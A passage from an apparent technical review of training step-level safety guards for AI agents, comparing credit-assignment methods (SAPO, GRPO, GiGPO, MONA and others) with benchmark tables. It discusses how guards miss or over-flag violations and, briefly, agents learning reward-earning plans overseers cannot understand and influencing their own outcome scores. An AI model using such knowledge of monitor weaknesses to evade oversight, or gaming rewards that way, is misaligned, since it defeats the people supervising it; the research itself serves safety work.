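Turns 1 and 3 get no credit because nobody sampled an alternative at either turn. The shared score had slightly reinforced passing at turn 3, and that effect is gone.

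The comparison requires at least two replays to reach the same prefix, and early interventions make that less likely. If a guard wrongly stopped at one safe step in four, an average of about 1.4 of its eight replays would reach the seventh step, so a violation there would often produce no training signal. Since the text is recorded, a developer could sample eight responses at every prefix regardless of earlier verdicts, though this would take more computation.

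Gu and colleagues leave out GRPO's division by the standard deviation so that small preferences stay small. If one response asks and another stops at a clarification step, their advantages are +0.5 and −0.5. If one response stops and another continues at the last preventable step, their advantages are +2 and −2. Dividing by the standard deviation would turn both pairs into +1 and −1, and training would then penalize an unnecessarily firm response as heavily as a missed violation.

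Dividing by the standard deviation would also give more weight to steps that the guard nearly always gets right. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) shows that with scores of 0 or 1 and large groups, GRPO in effect maximises $2\arcsin\sqrt{p}$ instead of the success rate $p$. A small improvement in $p$ therefore has a weight of $1/\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, which is 2 when the guard succeeds half the time and about 10 when it succeeds 99% of the time. Most routine steps are closer to the second case.

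### Equal weight for safe and intervention steps

Comparison at one prefix does not solve the problem of numbers, so SAPO also weights the responses. It gives half of the total weight to steps labelled Continue and half to steps that call for intervention. The label decides the class, whatever the guard answered. Response $i$ has the weight

$$w_i=\frac{q_d}{|\mathcal{K}_d|\,|\mathcal{I}_c|}$$

where $q_d$ is the share of its class (1/2 when the batch contains both), $|\mathcal{K}_d|$ is the number of runs with steps in that class, and $|\mathcal{I}_c|$ is the number of such steps in the response's own run. If a batch held only the four runs, the three decisions at turn 4 would have half the weight instead of 3/14.

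Dividing by the number of steps gives decisions in short runs more weight. In the example, run C's wrong block has 1.5 times the weight of a correct pass at turn 2. This does less harm than under a shared score, because the weight changes only the size of an advantage that already has the right sign, and the advantages at turn 1 remain zero.

Giving the two classes equal total weight corrects the imbalance but also makes the guard quicker to intervene, an effect Gu and colleagues do not discuss. With scores of +1 and −1 and no weighting, a guard should intervene when the probability that intervention is right exceeds 0.50. If 15% of steps call for intervention and together they carry half the weight, that threshold falls to roughly 0.15. *StepGuard* also reweights its two classes, based on their sizes and the guard's accuracy on each.

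Gu and colleagues prove that, ignoring clipping and some other details, the average SAPO update maximises

$$\sum_x W_x\,\bar\sigma_\theta(x)$$

where $W_x$ is the total weight of the responses at prefix $x$ and $\bar\sigma_\theta(x)$ is the average score that the current guard would earn there. No term refers to later verdicts. The proof takes the visited prefixes and the weights as given, although both depend on where the guard intervenes, and Gu and colleagues rely on experiments rather than claiming that the method must converge.

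### What local credit gives up

In the threshold rule for TurnGate, $V$ was the return a guard can expect from later turns if it passes. SAPO sets $V$ to zero. The guard receives a reward of −1 for stopping a legitimate agent at either the second or the nineteenth of twenty steps, although the earlier stop loses far more work.

This does little damage on recorded trajectories. The labels fix the best verdict at every step, and no verdict changes the text that follows, so the guard learns nothing about the current step from later steps. Information about the size of some mistakes is lost, but a developer can restore it by giving early false alarms a larger penalty in the table.

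Local credit is riskier when the guard's decision changes what happens next. If TrajSafe asks a user about their role, the question's value depends largely on the answer. StepSafe has a mild form of this problem because Ask pauses the task for clarification in deployment but ends the replay in training. Training therefore rewards asking at the right step without testing whether the question was useful or how the guard uses the reply.

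*Group-in-Group Policy Optimization for LLM Agent Training* (Feng, Xue and colleagues, 2025) introduces GiGPO, a method for training agents that act in an environment. GiGPO groups the actions that different runs took in the same state and compares their discounted returns, which include later rewards. In the paper's shopping example, one agent opens the wrong item, goes back to the results page and chooses the right one. Another agent moves from the same results to the next page and never finds the item. GiGPO ranks the right item first, the wrong one second and the next page last. The ranking comes from the later rewards, so nobody has to judge the individual clicks. GiGPO then adds the credit from this comparison to a score shared by the whole run.

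With a recorded dialogue, however, the same method brings back the noise that StepSafe avoids. In the four runs, the identical passes at turn 1 have undiscounted returns of 4 for run A, 2 for B and D, and 0 for C. Subtracting the mean gives credits of +2 for A, 0 for B and D, and −2 for C. *PGPO* (2026) similarly criticizes GiGPO because its credit for each step still comes from the outcome of that step's own run. As a remedy, *AdaStep* (2026) proposes reducing this credit where differences between the actions explain little of the variation in returns. At turn 1 of the example, they explain none of the variation because all four actions are the same.

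A value model like the one in PPO can also keep $V$ while removing much of the noise. If its predictions were exact, every Continue at a given prefix would get the same credit for the future, and Continue could still be worth more early in a long task. In practice, the predictions contain errors. A developer could instead estimate the value of each step from extra runs, but Gu and colleagues argue this is unnecessary when labels already define the right verdict.

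Local credit can also work in live interaction if the score for each step already includes an estimate of the future. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, a paper from Google DeepMind, train an agent to choose the action that maximises

$$r^I(s_t,a_t)+r^A(s_t,a_t)$$

with no sum over later steps. Here $s_t$ is the state, $a_t$ the action and $r^I$ its immediate reward. The second term, $r^A$, is an overseer's judgement of how much the action improves future prospects. The aim is to stop an agent from learning plans over several steps that earn reward in ways the overseer does not understand. The price is that the agent also fails to learn good plans that the overseer cannot recognise, and Farquhar and colleagues do not recommend the method for current systems.

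How well this works depends on the overseer's foresight. When Farquhar and colleagues added noise to the overseer's scores in a small grid world, an agent that optimised only the next step became less reliable. With noisier scores, an agent had to look further ahead to do the task well.

StepSafe's table works much like $r^A$, because the labeller knows where the trajectory is heading and the guard gets that foresight through the score. Farquhar and colleagues warn against basing $r^A$ on the actual outcomes of an action, since the agent can then learn to influence those outcomes. StepSafe's labels depend on how each trajectory ended, but the guard did not influence that ending. The warning would apply if developers labelled live runs in which the guard had already influenced the agent.

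Scores for separate turns can also mislead in live interaction because the quality of earlier turns affects the scores of later ones. In *TRIP-Bench* (2026), a benchmark and training method for agents that serve a user over many turns, a slightly worse reply may score higher because it builds on a good earlier plan. The method subtracts the previous turn's reward from the current turn's, so each turn is rewarded for the improvement it made, and it does not pass advantages between turns. StepSafe does not need this correction because all responses at a given prefix follow the same text.

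### Teaching the explanation

SAPO applies the same advantage to every token of a response, so a correct verdict reinforces irrelevant remarks in the explanation along with useful ones. It also provides no training signal when all the responses at a prefix score the same. Gu and colleagues sampled eight verdicts from the fine-tuned guard on each of 4,111 prefixes. All eight made the correct choice between intervening and continuing on 54.8% of the prefixes. All eight were wrong on 5.0%, where SAPO has no correct verdict to compare with the wrong ones.

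Their second method, adaptive feedback self-distillation, gives each token its own credit. The same model acts as both teacher and student. The teacher gets extra information $\rho$ from the labels and computes how likely it would have been to write each token that the student wrote. For token $o_j$ after the tokens $o_{<j}$,

$$\Delta_j=\log\pi_\theta(o_j\mid x,\rho,o_{<j})-\log\pi_\theta(o_j\mid x,o_{<j}),\qquad g_j=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta\Delta_j}}$$

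Training reinforces the token in proportion to the gate $g_j$, with $\beta=5$ (this $\beta$ is not the weight of the KL penalty). The gate is 0.97 if the extra information doubles the token's probability, 0.5 if it makes no difference, and 0.03 if it halves the probability. Every gate is positive, but the probabilities of all possible tokens must add up to 1, so on average training raises the probabilities of only those tokens with above-average gates. The gate comes from *Self-Distilled Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which used it to supplement reinforcement learning with token-level guidance. StepSafe gives this loss a weight of only 0.01.

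On steps that call for intervention, the teacher receives the correct verdict and a description of the violation. Safe steps have no violation to describe, so Gu and colleagues collect explanations from the guard's false alarms. During training, they group these alarms by the failure the guard claimed and the kind of action involved. Once a group has at least three false alarms from two or more trajectories, the guard writes a rule stating when such an action is harmless. For the agent that handles personal data for an authorised report, the rule might be that reading such data is acceptable when the access policy permits it for the task.

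Before the teacher can use a rule, it must clear at least half of a sample of up to three of the false alarms that led to it, and none of up to five known violations in the same category. Those violations include the unsafe twins of benign trajectories. If a rule clears a violation, the guard gets one chance to rewrite the rule. The collection holds at most 64 rules, and training favours those that have reduced false alarms. The deployed guard receives neither the labels nor the rules.

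Giving the teacher extra information can make an agent worse. In *Multi-Turn Agent Self-Distillation with Compressed Hindsight* (2026), agents got worse when the teacher saw a complete successful run, but improved modestly when it saw only the immediate response to each action. The paper attributes the decline to information about later actions that did not fit the current decision. *When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts* (2026) found a larger decline in video-editing agents, whose overall score fell from 0.284 to 0.044 after self-distillation with suggestions for each turn. StepSafe is less at risk because its teacher must explain the verdict from evidence already visible, and because SAPO still scores the verdict.

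### Results on agent-safety tests

Gu and colleagues tested StepSafe on 4,033 trajectories from five benchmarks. Their main measure is Youden's J:

$$J=\text{recall}+\text{utility}-1$$

Recall is the share of unsafe trajectories that the guard flags at any step, and utility is the share of safe trajectories that it never flags. A guard that ignores its input has a J of 0, whether it flags everything or nothing, and a perfect guard has a J of 1. The figures below are multiplied by 100. "Not stopped in time" is the share of unsafe trajectories with no intervention at or before the last preventable step.

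| Guard | Not stopped in time | Utility | J |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDoG | 8.2 | 41.3 | 34.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 18.0 | 82.5 | 66.6 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 21.0 | 74.9 | 55.7 |
| StepSafe-8B | 21.7 | 74.8 | 54.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22.2 | 88.5 | 64.0 |
| StepSafe-4B | 27.6 | 80.0 | 53.0 |
| StepGuard | 32.7 | 78.5 | 46.2 |
| Qwen3-4B, untrained | 33.3 | 64.1 | 28.5 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 47.0 | 80.9 | 28.9 |

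StepSafe-4B scored a J of 53.0, compared with 46.2 for StepGuard, the best of the other open guards. Three training runs with different seeds averaged 52.9, with a standard deviation of 0.8, so the lead does not depend on a single run. StepSafe-8B came close to GPT-5.6 Luna, the model that labelled its training data. AgentDoG stopped more of the unsafe trajectories in time, but it flagged 58.7% of the safe ones.

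The test measures utility as the absence of an alarm because no agent had to finish a live task. An Ask counts as an alarm only if the guard also scores the risk at 50 or more out of 100, so an Ask with a lower score does not reduce measured utility, even though it would interrupt a user.

The lead over StepGuard says little about how to assign credit, because the two guards learned from different data. After supervised fine-tuning alone, StepSafe already had a J of 46.2, the same as StepGuard's. The later stages added the rest:

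| Stage of training | Not stopped in time | Utility | J | Pairs judged correctly | Both of a pair flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 35.4 | 81.8 | 46.2 | 70.9 | 15.3 |
| With SAPO | 27.2 | 79.1 | 51.9 | 68.2 | 23.2 |
| With SAPO and self-distillation | 27.6 | 80.0 | 53.0 | 75.5 | 16.5 |

The last two columns cover 327 pairs, each a safe and an unsafe trajectory of the same task. SAPO made the guard catch more violations but also flag more of their safe counterparts, and the number of pairs judged correctly fell from about 232 to 223. Self-distillation raised that number to about 247. This increase is better evidence for self-distillation than the change in J, which is about as large as the variation between seeds. The pairs are not independent, though, because they come from only 36 tasks.

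Self-distillation helped less with the unanimous errors. On prefixes where all eight of the fine-tuned guard's verdicts had been wrong, the share of correct decisions rose to 15.1% with SAPO alone and 16.9% with both methods.

The false-alarm rules appear to matter more than the descriptions of violations. Adding only the descriptions lowered utility from 79.1 to 77.1, and adding the rules as well raised it to 80.0. Interventions two or more actions before the last preventable step fell from 22.8% with SAPO alone to 19.5% with the full method, while missed violations rose from 20.2% to 21.3%.

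Gu and colleagues also checked whether reinforcement learning helped only because it used more labels. Supervised training on all the steps labelled for the second stage, one at a time, produced a guard that mostly output Continue, with a J of 24.5. Keeping all the intervention steps but only two Continue steps for each raised J to 40.1. More labels alone were not enough, and the balance between the two classes made a large difference.

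### Local and shared credit compared

In another of these ablations, Gu and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B with four methods of assigning credit, without supervised fine-tuning first. This is the most direct comparison so far of step-level and trajectory-level credit in a guard.

| Method | Not stopped in time | Utility | J |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trajectory-level GRPO | 31.5 | 73.4 | 39.6 |
| Step-level GRPO | 34.8 | 74.3 | 34.8 |
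| GiGPO | 38.3 | 79.7 | 38.8 |
| SAPO | 26.4 | 70.1 | 41.2 |

SAPO performed best, raising J by 12.7 points from the untrained model's 28.5. Trajectory-level GRPO, which uses one shared score for the whole trajectory, came second with a gain of 11.1 points, ahead of the other two methods that assign credit more finely. Rewarding each step did not help by itself, which is consistent with Gu and colleagues' view that the choice of comparison matters.

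The gap of 1.6 points between SAPO and trajectory-level GRPO is small. Gu and colleagues report results from repeated seeds only for the finished guard. If each method varied as much across seeds, the difference between two methods would have a standard deviation of about 1.1 points. The choice of test trajectories adds uncertainty of about 1.4 points to each J, although some of it cancels when methods are compared, because all of them were tested on the same trajectories.

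Besides assigning credit differently from trajectory-level GRPO, SAPO adds stage scores and equal class weights. The weights alone would make a guard intervene more often, and SAPO did intervene more often, letting fewer violations through and flagging more safe trajectories. Adding the class weights to trajectory-level GRPO, or removing them from SAPO, would show how much the comparison at one prefix contributes. Gu and colleagues report neither test.

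Another of their experiments suggests how much such settings matter. Raising the score for a correct Continue before the signal from 1 to 1.25 increased the finished guard's utility from 80.0 to 84.3, but it also let more violations through, and J fell from 53.0 to 48.3. That change is about three times the gap between SAPO and trajectory-level GRPO. (At this setting StepSafe still had higher utility than StepGuard with almost the same share of violations not stopped in time.)

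The stage scores had little effect on J. A version of SAPO that rewarded only the correct choice between intervening and continuing reached 41.0, against 41.2 with the full table. With the full table, however, the share of unsafe trajectories in which the guard's first Stop came exactly at the boundary rose from 26.5% to 30.7%, and the share with any Stop rose from 62.9% to 71.7%.

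## What comparisons in mathematics and tool use show

Gu and colleagues' test of four credit methods is the closest thing to a controlled comparison on a guard, and it found small differences between them. Research on mathematics and tool use has produced more comparisons, but those tasks differ from a guard's. A guard chooses among two or three verdicts, while a reasoning model can write almost anything at each step. Guarded dialogues are also usually short. On recorded data, a guard's verdicts don't change the later text, whereas an agent's search query determines what it reads next.

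### Step labels in mathematics

Uesato and colleagues trained a 70-billion-parameter model on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. They measured how often the final answer was wrong and how often a solution with a correct answer contained a wrong step (the trace error). Annotators labeled steps by marking the first major mistake in a solution. Every earlier step counted as correct, and that step and all later ones counted as incorrect, much as one closure turn labels a whole dialogue.

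They then trained two reward models, which score solutions. The outcome model learned to predict, after each step, whether the final answer would be right. The process model learned to predict whether the steps so far were correct. Both can be used without reinforcement learning, by generating 96 solutions to a problem and using the scores to choose one. When a supervised model generated the solutions, the final-answer error was 14.8% with the outcome model and 14.1% with the process model.

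The reinforcement learning experiments used expert iteration, which samples many solutions, fine-tunes the model on the best ones and repeats. One version kept solutions with the right final answer. Another kept whichever of 96 complete solutions the outcome model scored highest. The third built each solution step by step, choosing whichever of 96 candidate steps the process model scored highest.

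| Reinforcement learning after supervised fine-tuning | Wrong answers, one attempt | Wrong answers, chosen from 96 | Trace error, chosen from 96 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.1% | 14.1% | 3.5% |
| Final answer only | 35.0% | 14.2% | 3.7% |
| Outcome model | 31.2% | 12.7% | 3.4% |
| Process model | 34.4% | 12.9% | 3.8% |

(In the last two columns, the process model chose the solution in the first and last rows, and the outcome model in the other two.)

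With 96 attempts, the two reward models led to nearly the same results. The trace errors come from 200 problems per model, so the difference between 3.4% and 3.8% is about one problem. The single-attempt column is more relevant to a guard, which gives one verdict, and the outcome model did better there by 3.2 points. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the reward model, because the two versions also search for solutions differently and the process model started from the outcome model's parameters. Still, it provides no evidence that human step labels improved reinforcement learning.

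One reason may be that the outcome model had learned to judge steps. Its predictions agreed with the human step labels 85% of the time, but only 77% of the time with the outcome labels it had trained on. Uesato and colleagues suspect that recognising a sound step is easier than working out the answer.

Outcome reward did worse on trace error when the model had seen few worked solutions. When training started from a model prompted with five examples and used only final answers, the final-answer error was 23.5%, close to the supervised model's 22.3%, but the trace error was 19.8%, compared with the supervised model's 11.4%. In one of these solutions, the model wrote that a man "goes out 6 face masks every day" and still reached the right number.

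Uesato and colleagues expect outcome and process feedback to agree more in mathematics than elsewhere, since wrong steps rarely lead to right answers. For a guard, the agreement depends on which outcome the developer scores. If a run on a harmful dialogue earns 1 only when the guard blocks exactly at the closure turn, every verdict must be correct, so the two kinds of feedback agree even more closely than in mathematics. If the run earns 1 whenever no harm occurs, a guard that blocks every first message gets a perfect score on harmful dialogues.

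### Verifiers and reasoning models

The result in *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman et al., 2023) is more favourable to step labels, but it concerns selecting answers. The researchers trained verifiers, which are reward models that judge solutions, on competition problems from the MATH dataset. They used the same training solutions for three versions and varied only the labels. A larger reward model labelled each step for one version and each whole solution for another, while the third used a check of the final answer. Each verifier then picked one of 500 solutions to each problem.

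Step labels gave the best results at every dataset size. Whole-solution labels from the larger model also did noticeably better than final-answer checks, which wrongly approve solutions that reach the right answer by bad reasoning. Part of the gap between step labels and final-answer labels therefore comes from errors in the final-answer labels. *TextualVerifier* (2025) reports 78.2% accuracy on MATH for the process-supervised model, and *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023) reports an improvement of about 8% over outcome supervision.

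This experiment does not test training a model on a verifier's scores. Choosing among 500 solutions is also an unusually hard test, because one wrong solution with a very high score is enough to cause an error. The result is more informative about supervised training for guards, because a verifier, like a guard, is a classifier that judges text. This verifier learned more from labels on individual steps than from labels on whole solutions. Shen and colleagues found something similar with TurnGate's supervised controls, though only after they gave the rare Block labels more weight.

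Later reasoning models made outcome rewards look much stronger. Zhang credits OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1 with showing that rewards for correct final answers can produce sophisticated reasoning. DeepSeek-R1 learned through GRPO with a reward for correctness, and its solutions to problems from AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, average about 23,000 tokens. If one score can train outputs of that length, a dialogue with four verdicts should not be too long for it. But these models do not show whether step rewards would have worked better with the same data and computation. They also had an advantage that guards usually lack, because a program can check a mathematical answer reliably and with little computation.

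### The same rewards at different turns

In tool use, Wei, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcing Multi-Turn Reasoning in LLM Agents via Fine-Grained Reward Structure*, separated two questions that comparisons often mix. They trained search agents with three kinds of reward:

- a terminal reward for the final answer;
- a merged reward, which adds the rewards for intermediate turns to the final one and pays the total at the end;
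- a per-turn reward, which pays the same amounts at the turns that earned them.

Comparing the first two shows the value of extra feedback. Comparing the last two shows the value of its placement.

The GRPO experiment used a two-turn task in which the agent searched Wikipedia and then answered a question. The PPO experiment allowed up to four turns, used a language model to judge each intermediate turn, and tested the agents on seven sets of questions. The scores are the share of answers that exactly matched the correct one.

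| Reward | GRPO, two-turn task | PPO, average of seven sets |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 0.047 | 0.174 |
| Terminal | 0 | 0.432 |
| Merged | 0.335 | 0.429 |
| Per turn | 0.501 | 0.447 |

Under GRPO, the agent with a terminal reward no longer used the search tool successfully and performed worse than the untrained model. Because that training run failed, it can't show how much accuracy a working outcome reward would have lost. The difference of 0.17 between merged and per-turn reward is more informative. Training with per-turn reward also varied less over ten runs.

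Even this difference reflects more than placement. If $A^I$ is the normalised advantage from the search rewards and $A^O$ the one from the final rewards, the per-turn version uses

$$A_{\text{search}}=A^I+\alpha A^O,\qquad A_{\text{answer}}=A^O$$

where $\alpha$ discounts later credit. The answer gets no credit for a good search. With merged reward, a run that searches well and answers wrongly can score above the group's average, and training then reinforces the wrong answer as well. But the per-turn version also normalises the two kinds of reward separately. This puts search rewards worth at most 0.7 on the same scale as final rewards worth up to 1.2, so the search counts for more than it did in the merged total.

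In principle, PPO gives a cleaner test of reward placement because its advantages come from a value model instead of a group average. The per-turn agent scored highest on all seven datasets, but its average lead was only 0.015 over terminal reward and 0.018 over merged reward. Wei and colleagues report these as relative gains of about 3.5% and 4.2%. They took the merged-reward result from an earlier paper, so it is not from a matched run. Correctly formatted outputs rose from 89.5% with terminal reward to 99.9% with per-turn reward, which may explain some of the gain in accuracy.

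The difference during training was larger. Across five runs, the agent trained with per-turn reward improved faster in the first 100 steps and more steadily afterwards, while the other agents varied widely and sometimes got worse. When a PPO baseline collapsed, Wei and colleagues reported its last stable checkpoint, so the table leaves out much of the performance lost to unstable training.

The per-turn version of GRPO would take far less computation for guards on recorded dialogues than for agents. An agent's actions change what follows, so sampling $G$ alternatives at every turn but the last produces $G^{K-1}$ runs over $K$ turns. With eight samples and four turns, that is 512 runs. The turns of a recorded dialogue are fixed, so a guard needs only 32 verdicts for eight samples at each of four turns.

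Wei and colleagues also trained agents on each turn as if it were a separate task. With per-turn rewards, the average score fell from 0.447 to 0.293. These agents often earned high intermediate rewards but low final ones, because a search can score well with the judge without leading to the answer. StepSafe also credits each step separately, but it trains on recorded trajectories, where doing so does little harm. The result is more of a concern for live monitors like TrajSafe.

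### Reward and credit tested separately

A value model can turn an outcome reward into different credit for each turn, so the turns need not share one score. In *VETTA*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested five credit methods on Sokoban, a puzzle in which an agent pushes boxes onto targets. They tested each method with a sparse reward and with a dense one that gives more feedback along the way.

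| Credit method | Solved, sparse reward | Solved, dense reward |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 28.7% | 60.9% |
| GiGPO | 63.8% | 47.7% |
| PPO, value for each token | 35.4% | 29.2% |
| PPO, value for each turn | 78.1% | 78.7% |
| VETTA, values for both | 84.9% | 80.7% |

Dense reward more than doubled GRPO's success rate, made almost no difference to PPO with turn values, and hurt GiGPO. With the sparse reward alone, changing the credit method moved the success rate by 56 points, more than any change in reward. A comparison that uses only plain GRPO can therefore make dense reward look necessary even when a better credit method would have closed the gap.

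Chen and colleagues measured variation by sampling repeatedly from each trained model, which doesn't capture variation between training runs. Their token-level PPO got worse with dense reward, while Wei and colleagues found that per-turn reward helped PPO on their own version of Sokoban. The smaller differences in the table may therefore not be reliable. The large differences are still a reason not to treat trajectory-level GRPO's result in Gu and colleagues' comparison as the best that outcome reward can do for a guard.

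### Deriving turn credit from the final answer

Tao, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *TRACE*, derive credit for each tool call without step labels or a trained value model. They take a frozen copy of the starting model and measure how likely it is to produce the known correct answer after each call. Let $\bar\ell_k$ be the average log-probability of the answer's tokens after $k$ calls. The credit for the next call is

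$$\delta_k=\log\frac{d_k}{d_{k+1}},\qquad d_k=-\bar\ell_k+\epsilon$$

where $\epsilon$ is a small positive constant. Suppose $\bar\ell$ starts at −4, rises to −2 after a search, stays there after a redundant search and reaches −1 when the agent opens the right page. Ignoring $\epsilon$, the three calls get credits of 0.69, 0 and 0.69. The total depends only on the first and last values, so an agent can't increase it by adding useless calls.

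Sometimes a search finds only a link, and the answer becomes more likely when the agent opens it. The full method therefore averages credit over the next few calls. It also adds GRPO's score for the final answer. With these changes, the exact cancellation no longer holds. On BrowseComp-Plus, a test of difficult searches, a 4-billion-parameter model improved from 7.2 to 35.6 and a 30-billion-parameter model from 8.4 to 42.6. Those gains are measured against the untrained models, so they include the effect of all the reinforcement learning, not just the turn credit.

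This kind of credit would not help train a guard on recorded dialogues. If the guard passes turn 2, the prefix at turn 3 contains the user's next message, and any change in the likelihood of harm reflects that message rather than the guard's verdict. The method suits a live monitor better, because a useful intervention should make a harmful ending less likely.

Recorded dialogues allow a simpler comparison. Zhang shows that trying two actions from the same restored state gives an unbiased estimate of the difference between them if everything afterwards follows the same rules. For an agent, feeding the same text back in may not restore the state, because a website or another hidden part of the environment may have changed. Replays of a recorded dialogue meet the condition, so comparing a Pass with a Block at one turn isolates the effect of the verdict.

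### Better runs with worse steps

Outcome reward can improve whole runs without improving typical decisions. In *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026) compared agents before and after GRPO by sampling 16 actions from each at the same states. They used two tasks where they could score single steps: FrozenLake, a grid game whose best moves a program can compute, and a coding task where tests can check each version of the code.

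The trained agent chose better actions at only 42.8% of the FrozenLake states and 46.8% of the coding states. When Zhu and colleagues inserted a mistake into the previous step, these figures rose to 65.7% and 67.3%. During training on the coding task, the reward for whole runs rose by 0.331, while the average quality of individual steps fell by 0.097. Training had made the agents better at recovering from errors but worse at avoiding them.

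A guard has little use for the ability to recover from mistakes, because a wrong block ends the dialogue, and if the guard passes the closure turn, the user already has the harmful reply. A guard rewarded only for an exact block loses that reward with any mistake, whereas an agent can waste several moves and still earn full reward. The decline in step quality may therefore not carry over to TurnGate-style guards. TrajSafe is closer to the agents in the study, because a later intervention can make up for a missed one, and two interventions on a malicious goal are penalized no more heavily than one.

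Exact step rewards helped on FrozenLake, particularly when the agent had few turns. GiGPO, which derives step credit from outcomes, also helped the smaller model. With a quarter of the usual turns, that model solved 38.4% of games in at least one of eight attempts after GiGPO, compared with 28.7% after GRPO and 30.3% before training. On a function-calling benchmark without exact step scores, GiGPO and PPO did little better than GRPO. Guards with good turn labels are closer to the more favourable FrozenLake case, though disagreement about where to place the labels makes them less exact than computed game values.

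Zhu and colleagues also improved individual steps without rewarding them directly. They varied the turn limit during training and gave no reward to runs that exceeded it. On FrozenLake, this raised GRPO's score with a quarter of the turns from 28.7% to 37.6%. An outcome reward can thus discourage poor decisions if those decisions reduce it. The limit on interventions in TrajSafe's reward has the same purpose.

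### When totals carry enough information

*Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (Jia, Rakhlin and Xie, 2025) makes the strongest theoretical case for outcome data. It compares how much data a learner needs when it sees only the total reward for each recorded run with how much it needs when it sees the reward at every step. The disadvantage of seeing only the total grows at most polynomially with the number of steps, whereas earlier analyses had suggested exponential growth.

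The method fits a function that assigns a reward to each step so that the rewards in each run add up to its recorded total. In the earlier example with per-turn rewards, the classifier in run A passed the first three turns and blocked at turn 4, for a total of 4. In run B it passed all four, for a total of 2. The runs differ only at turn 4, so blocking there must be worth 2 more than passing, even though the learner received no separate reward for that turn. With enough overlapping runs, the learner can recover the differences it needs to choose between policies.

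Let $J(\pi)$ be the true average reward of a policy $\pi$, and $J_{\hat r}(\pi)$ the estimate from the fitted step rewards. With probability at least $1-\delta$, and up to constant factors,

$$|J_{\hat r}(\pi)-J(\pi)|\lesssim H^{3/2}\sqrt{\frac{C\,\log(|\mathcal R|/\delta)}{n}}$$

Here $H$ is the number of steps, $n$ the number of recorded runs, and $|\mathcal R|$ the number of reward functions under consideration. The coverage term $C$ measures how much more often $\pi$ takes some action in some state than the recorded policy did. If runs become twice as long, the learner may need eight times as many of them to keep the same guarantee. The guarantee is an upper limit on the error, so actual training may need much less data.

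Jia and colleagues show that, surprisingly, it is enough for the data to cover individual actions in individual states, which many different runs can share. A learner that had to see whole runs would need an enormous dataset, because if the recorded policy makes 20 random choices between two actions, any particular run has a probability of about one in a million.

The proof assumes that the total is exactly the sum of the step rewards, that the true reward function is among those considered, and that the current state contains everything relevant to the future. The last assumption is problematic for language models because their state is usually the whole preceding text. Two different histories therefore never lead to the same state, and Jia and colleagues note that coverage then essentially means coverage of whole runs again.

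A guard on recorded dialogues mostly avoids this problem. The dialogue continues only if the guard passes the turn, so a four-turn dialogue has five possible runs: a block at any of the four turns, or no block. Suppose the guard that produced the data passes each of the first three turns with probability 0.9 and blocks turn 4 with probability 0.3. Its least likely run is a block at turn 3, which has probability 0.081, so $C$ is below 13 for any new guard. A live monitor that writes free text has no such limit on the number of possible runs.

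Jia and colleagues also analyse step rewards derived from outcomes. They prove that a policy's advantages are valid step rewards, while its expected final scores can lead to a worse policy. Suppose a monitor would certainly succeed by ending a conversation now, and would succeed with probability 0.8 if it kept passing. If the reward for each decision is the expected final score, ending the conversation gives 1 but passing twice gives 1.6, so the monitor learns to wait. If the reward is instead the advantage under a policy that always passes, ending the conversation gives 0.2 and passing gives 0, which favours ending it.

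The theory may save less labelling for guards, though, than it does in mathematics, where a program can check the final answer without examining any steps. Rewarding a guard for blocking at exactly the right turn requires labelling the closure turn, which also supplies the turn labels. An outcome that ignores exact timing, as TrajSafe's does, takes less work to label, but then no amount of data can recover the closure turn from the totals.

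## Why training becomes unstable or lopsided

Training a guard can be unstable, meaning that a run collapses partway through or gives a different result each time a developer repeats it. Training can also run smoothly but consistently produce a lopsided guard, which blocks far too much or far too little. Repeating the run with another random seed helps distinguish the two problems, because a lopsided guard will usually come out lopsided again.

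### When always passing looks accurate

When only the last turn of a ten-turn dialogue is unsafe, a guard that passes every turn has 90% per-turn accuracy but misses the harm. If half of the dialogues are like this and the other half are benign and just as long, its accuracy rises to 95%, and it still detects no unsafe turns. Outcome-only reward is less exposed to this problem because it gives one score per dialogue, so always passing earns full reward on only half of the dialogues.

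Accuracy per turn can also hide excessive blocking. A guard that wrongly blocks 2% of safe turns will block about 18% of safe ten-turn dialogues if its mistakes are independent.

The imbalance in StepSafe's data had this effect on the guard that Gu and colleagues trained by supervision on each labelled step separately. It passed most steps and failed to stop 67.1% of unsafe trajectories in time. But class counts alone don't determine which way a guard errs. Training on the same steps, arranged as one conversation per trajectory, cut that figure to 31.5% and raised the share of safe trajectories flagged from 13.7% to 29.3%. Gu and colleagues do not explain the difference.

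### How Balance-GRPO works

After supervised fine-tuning, the guard in *StepGuard* classified 91.1% of unsafe examples correctly but only 69.3% of safe ones, although its training data contained equal numbers of each. *StepGuard* addresses this with Balance-GRPO, which measures the guard's accuracy on each class during training and gives more weight to whichever class has lower accuracy.

StepGuard treats each proposed action as a separate input. It therefore has step-level labels and rewards but passes no credit between steps. (Half of its training examples instead ask for one verdict on a complete trajectory.) For each input $i$, the guard samples eight responses. Response $j$ gives a safety label $\hat Y_{i,j}$ and a risk category $\hat R_{i,j}$, such as an instruction hidden in a web page, and earns

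$$r_{i,j}=\frac{\mathbb{I}[\hat Y_{i,j}=Y_i]}{2}\left(1+\mathbb{I}[\hat R_{i,j}=R_i]\right)$$

where $Y_i$ and $R_i$ are the correct answers. A wrong safety label scores 0, a correct label with the wrong category 0.5, and a fully correct response 1. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to practical problems in reinforcement learning, recommends giving credit for secondary goals only when the main answer is right. Otherwise, whichever part of the reward varies most tends to dominate training.

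GRPO then turns the eight rewards into advantages $A_{i,j}$ in the usual way, and Balance-GRPO multiplies them by two factors. The first corrects for class counts:

$$c_i=\mathrm{clip}\left(\frac{|\mathcal B|}{2n_{Y_i}},\,c_{\min},\,c_{\max}\right)$$

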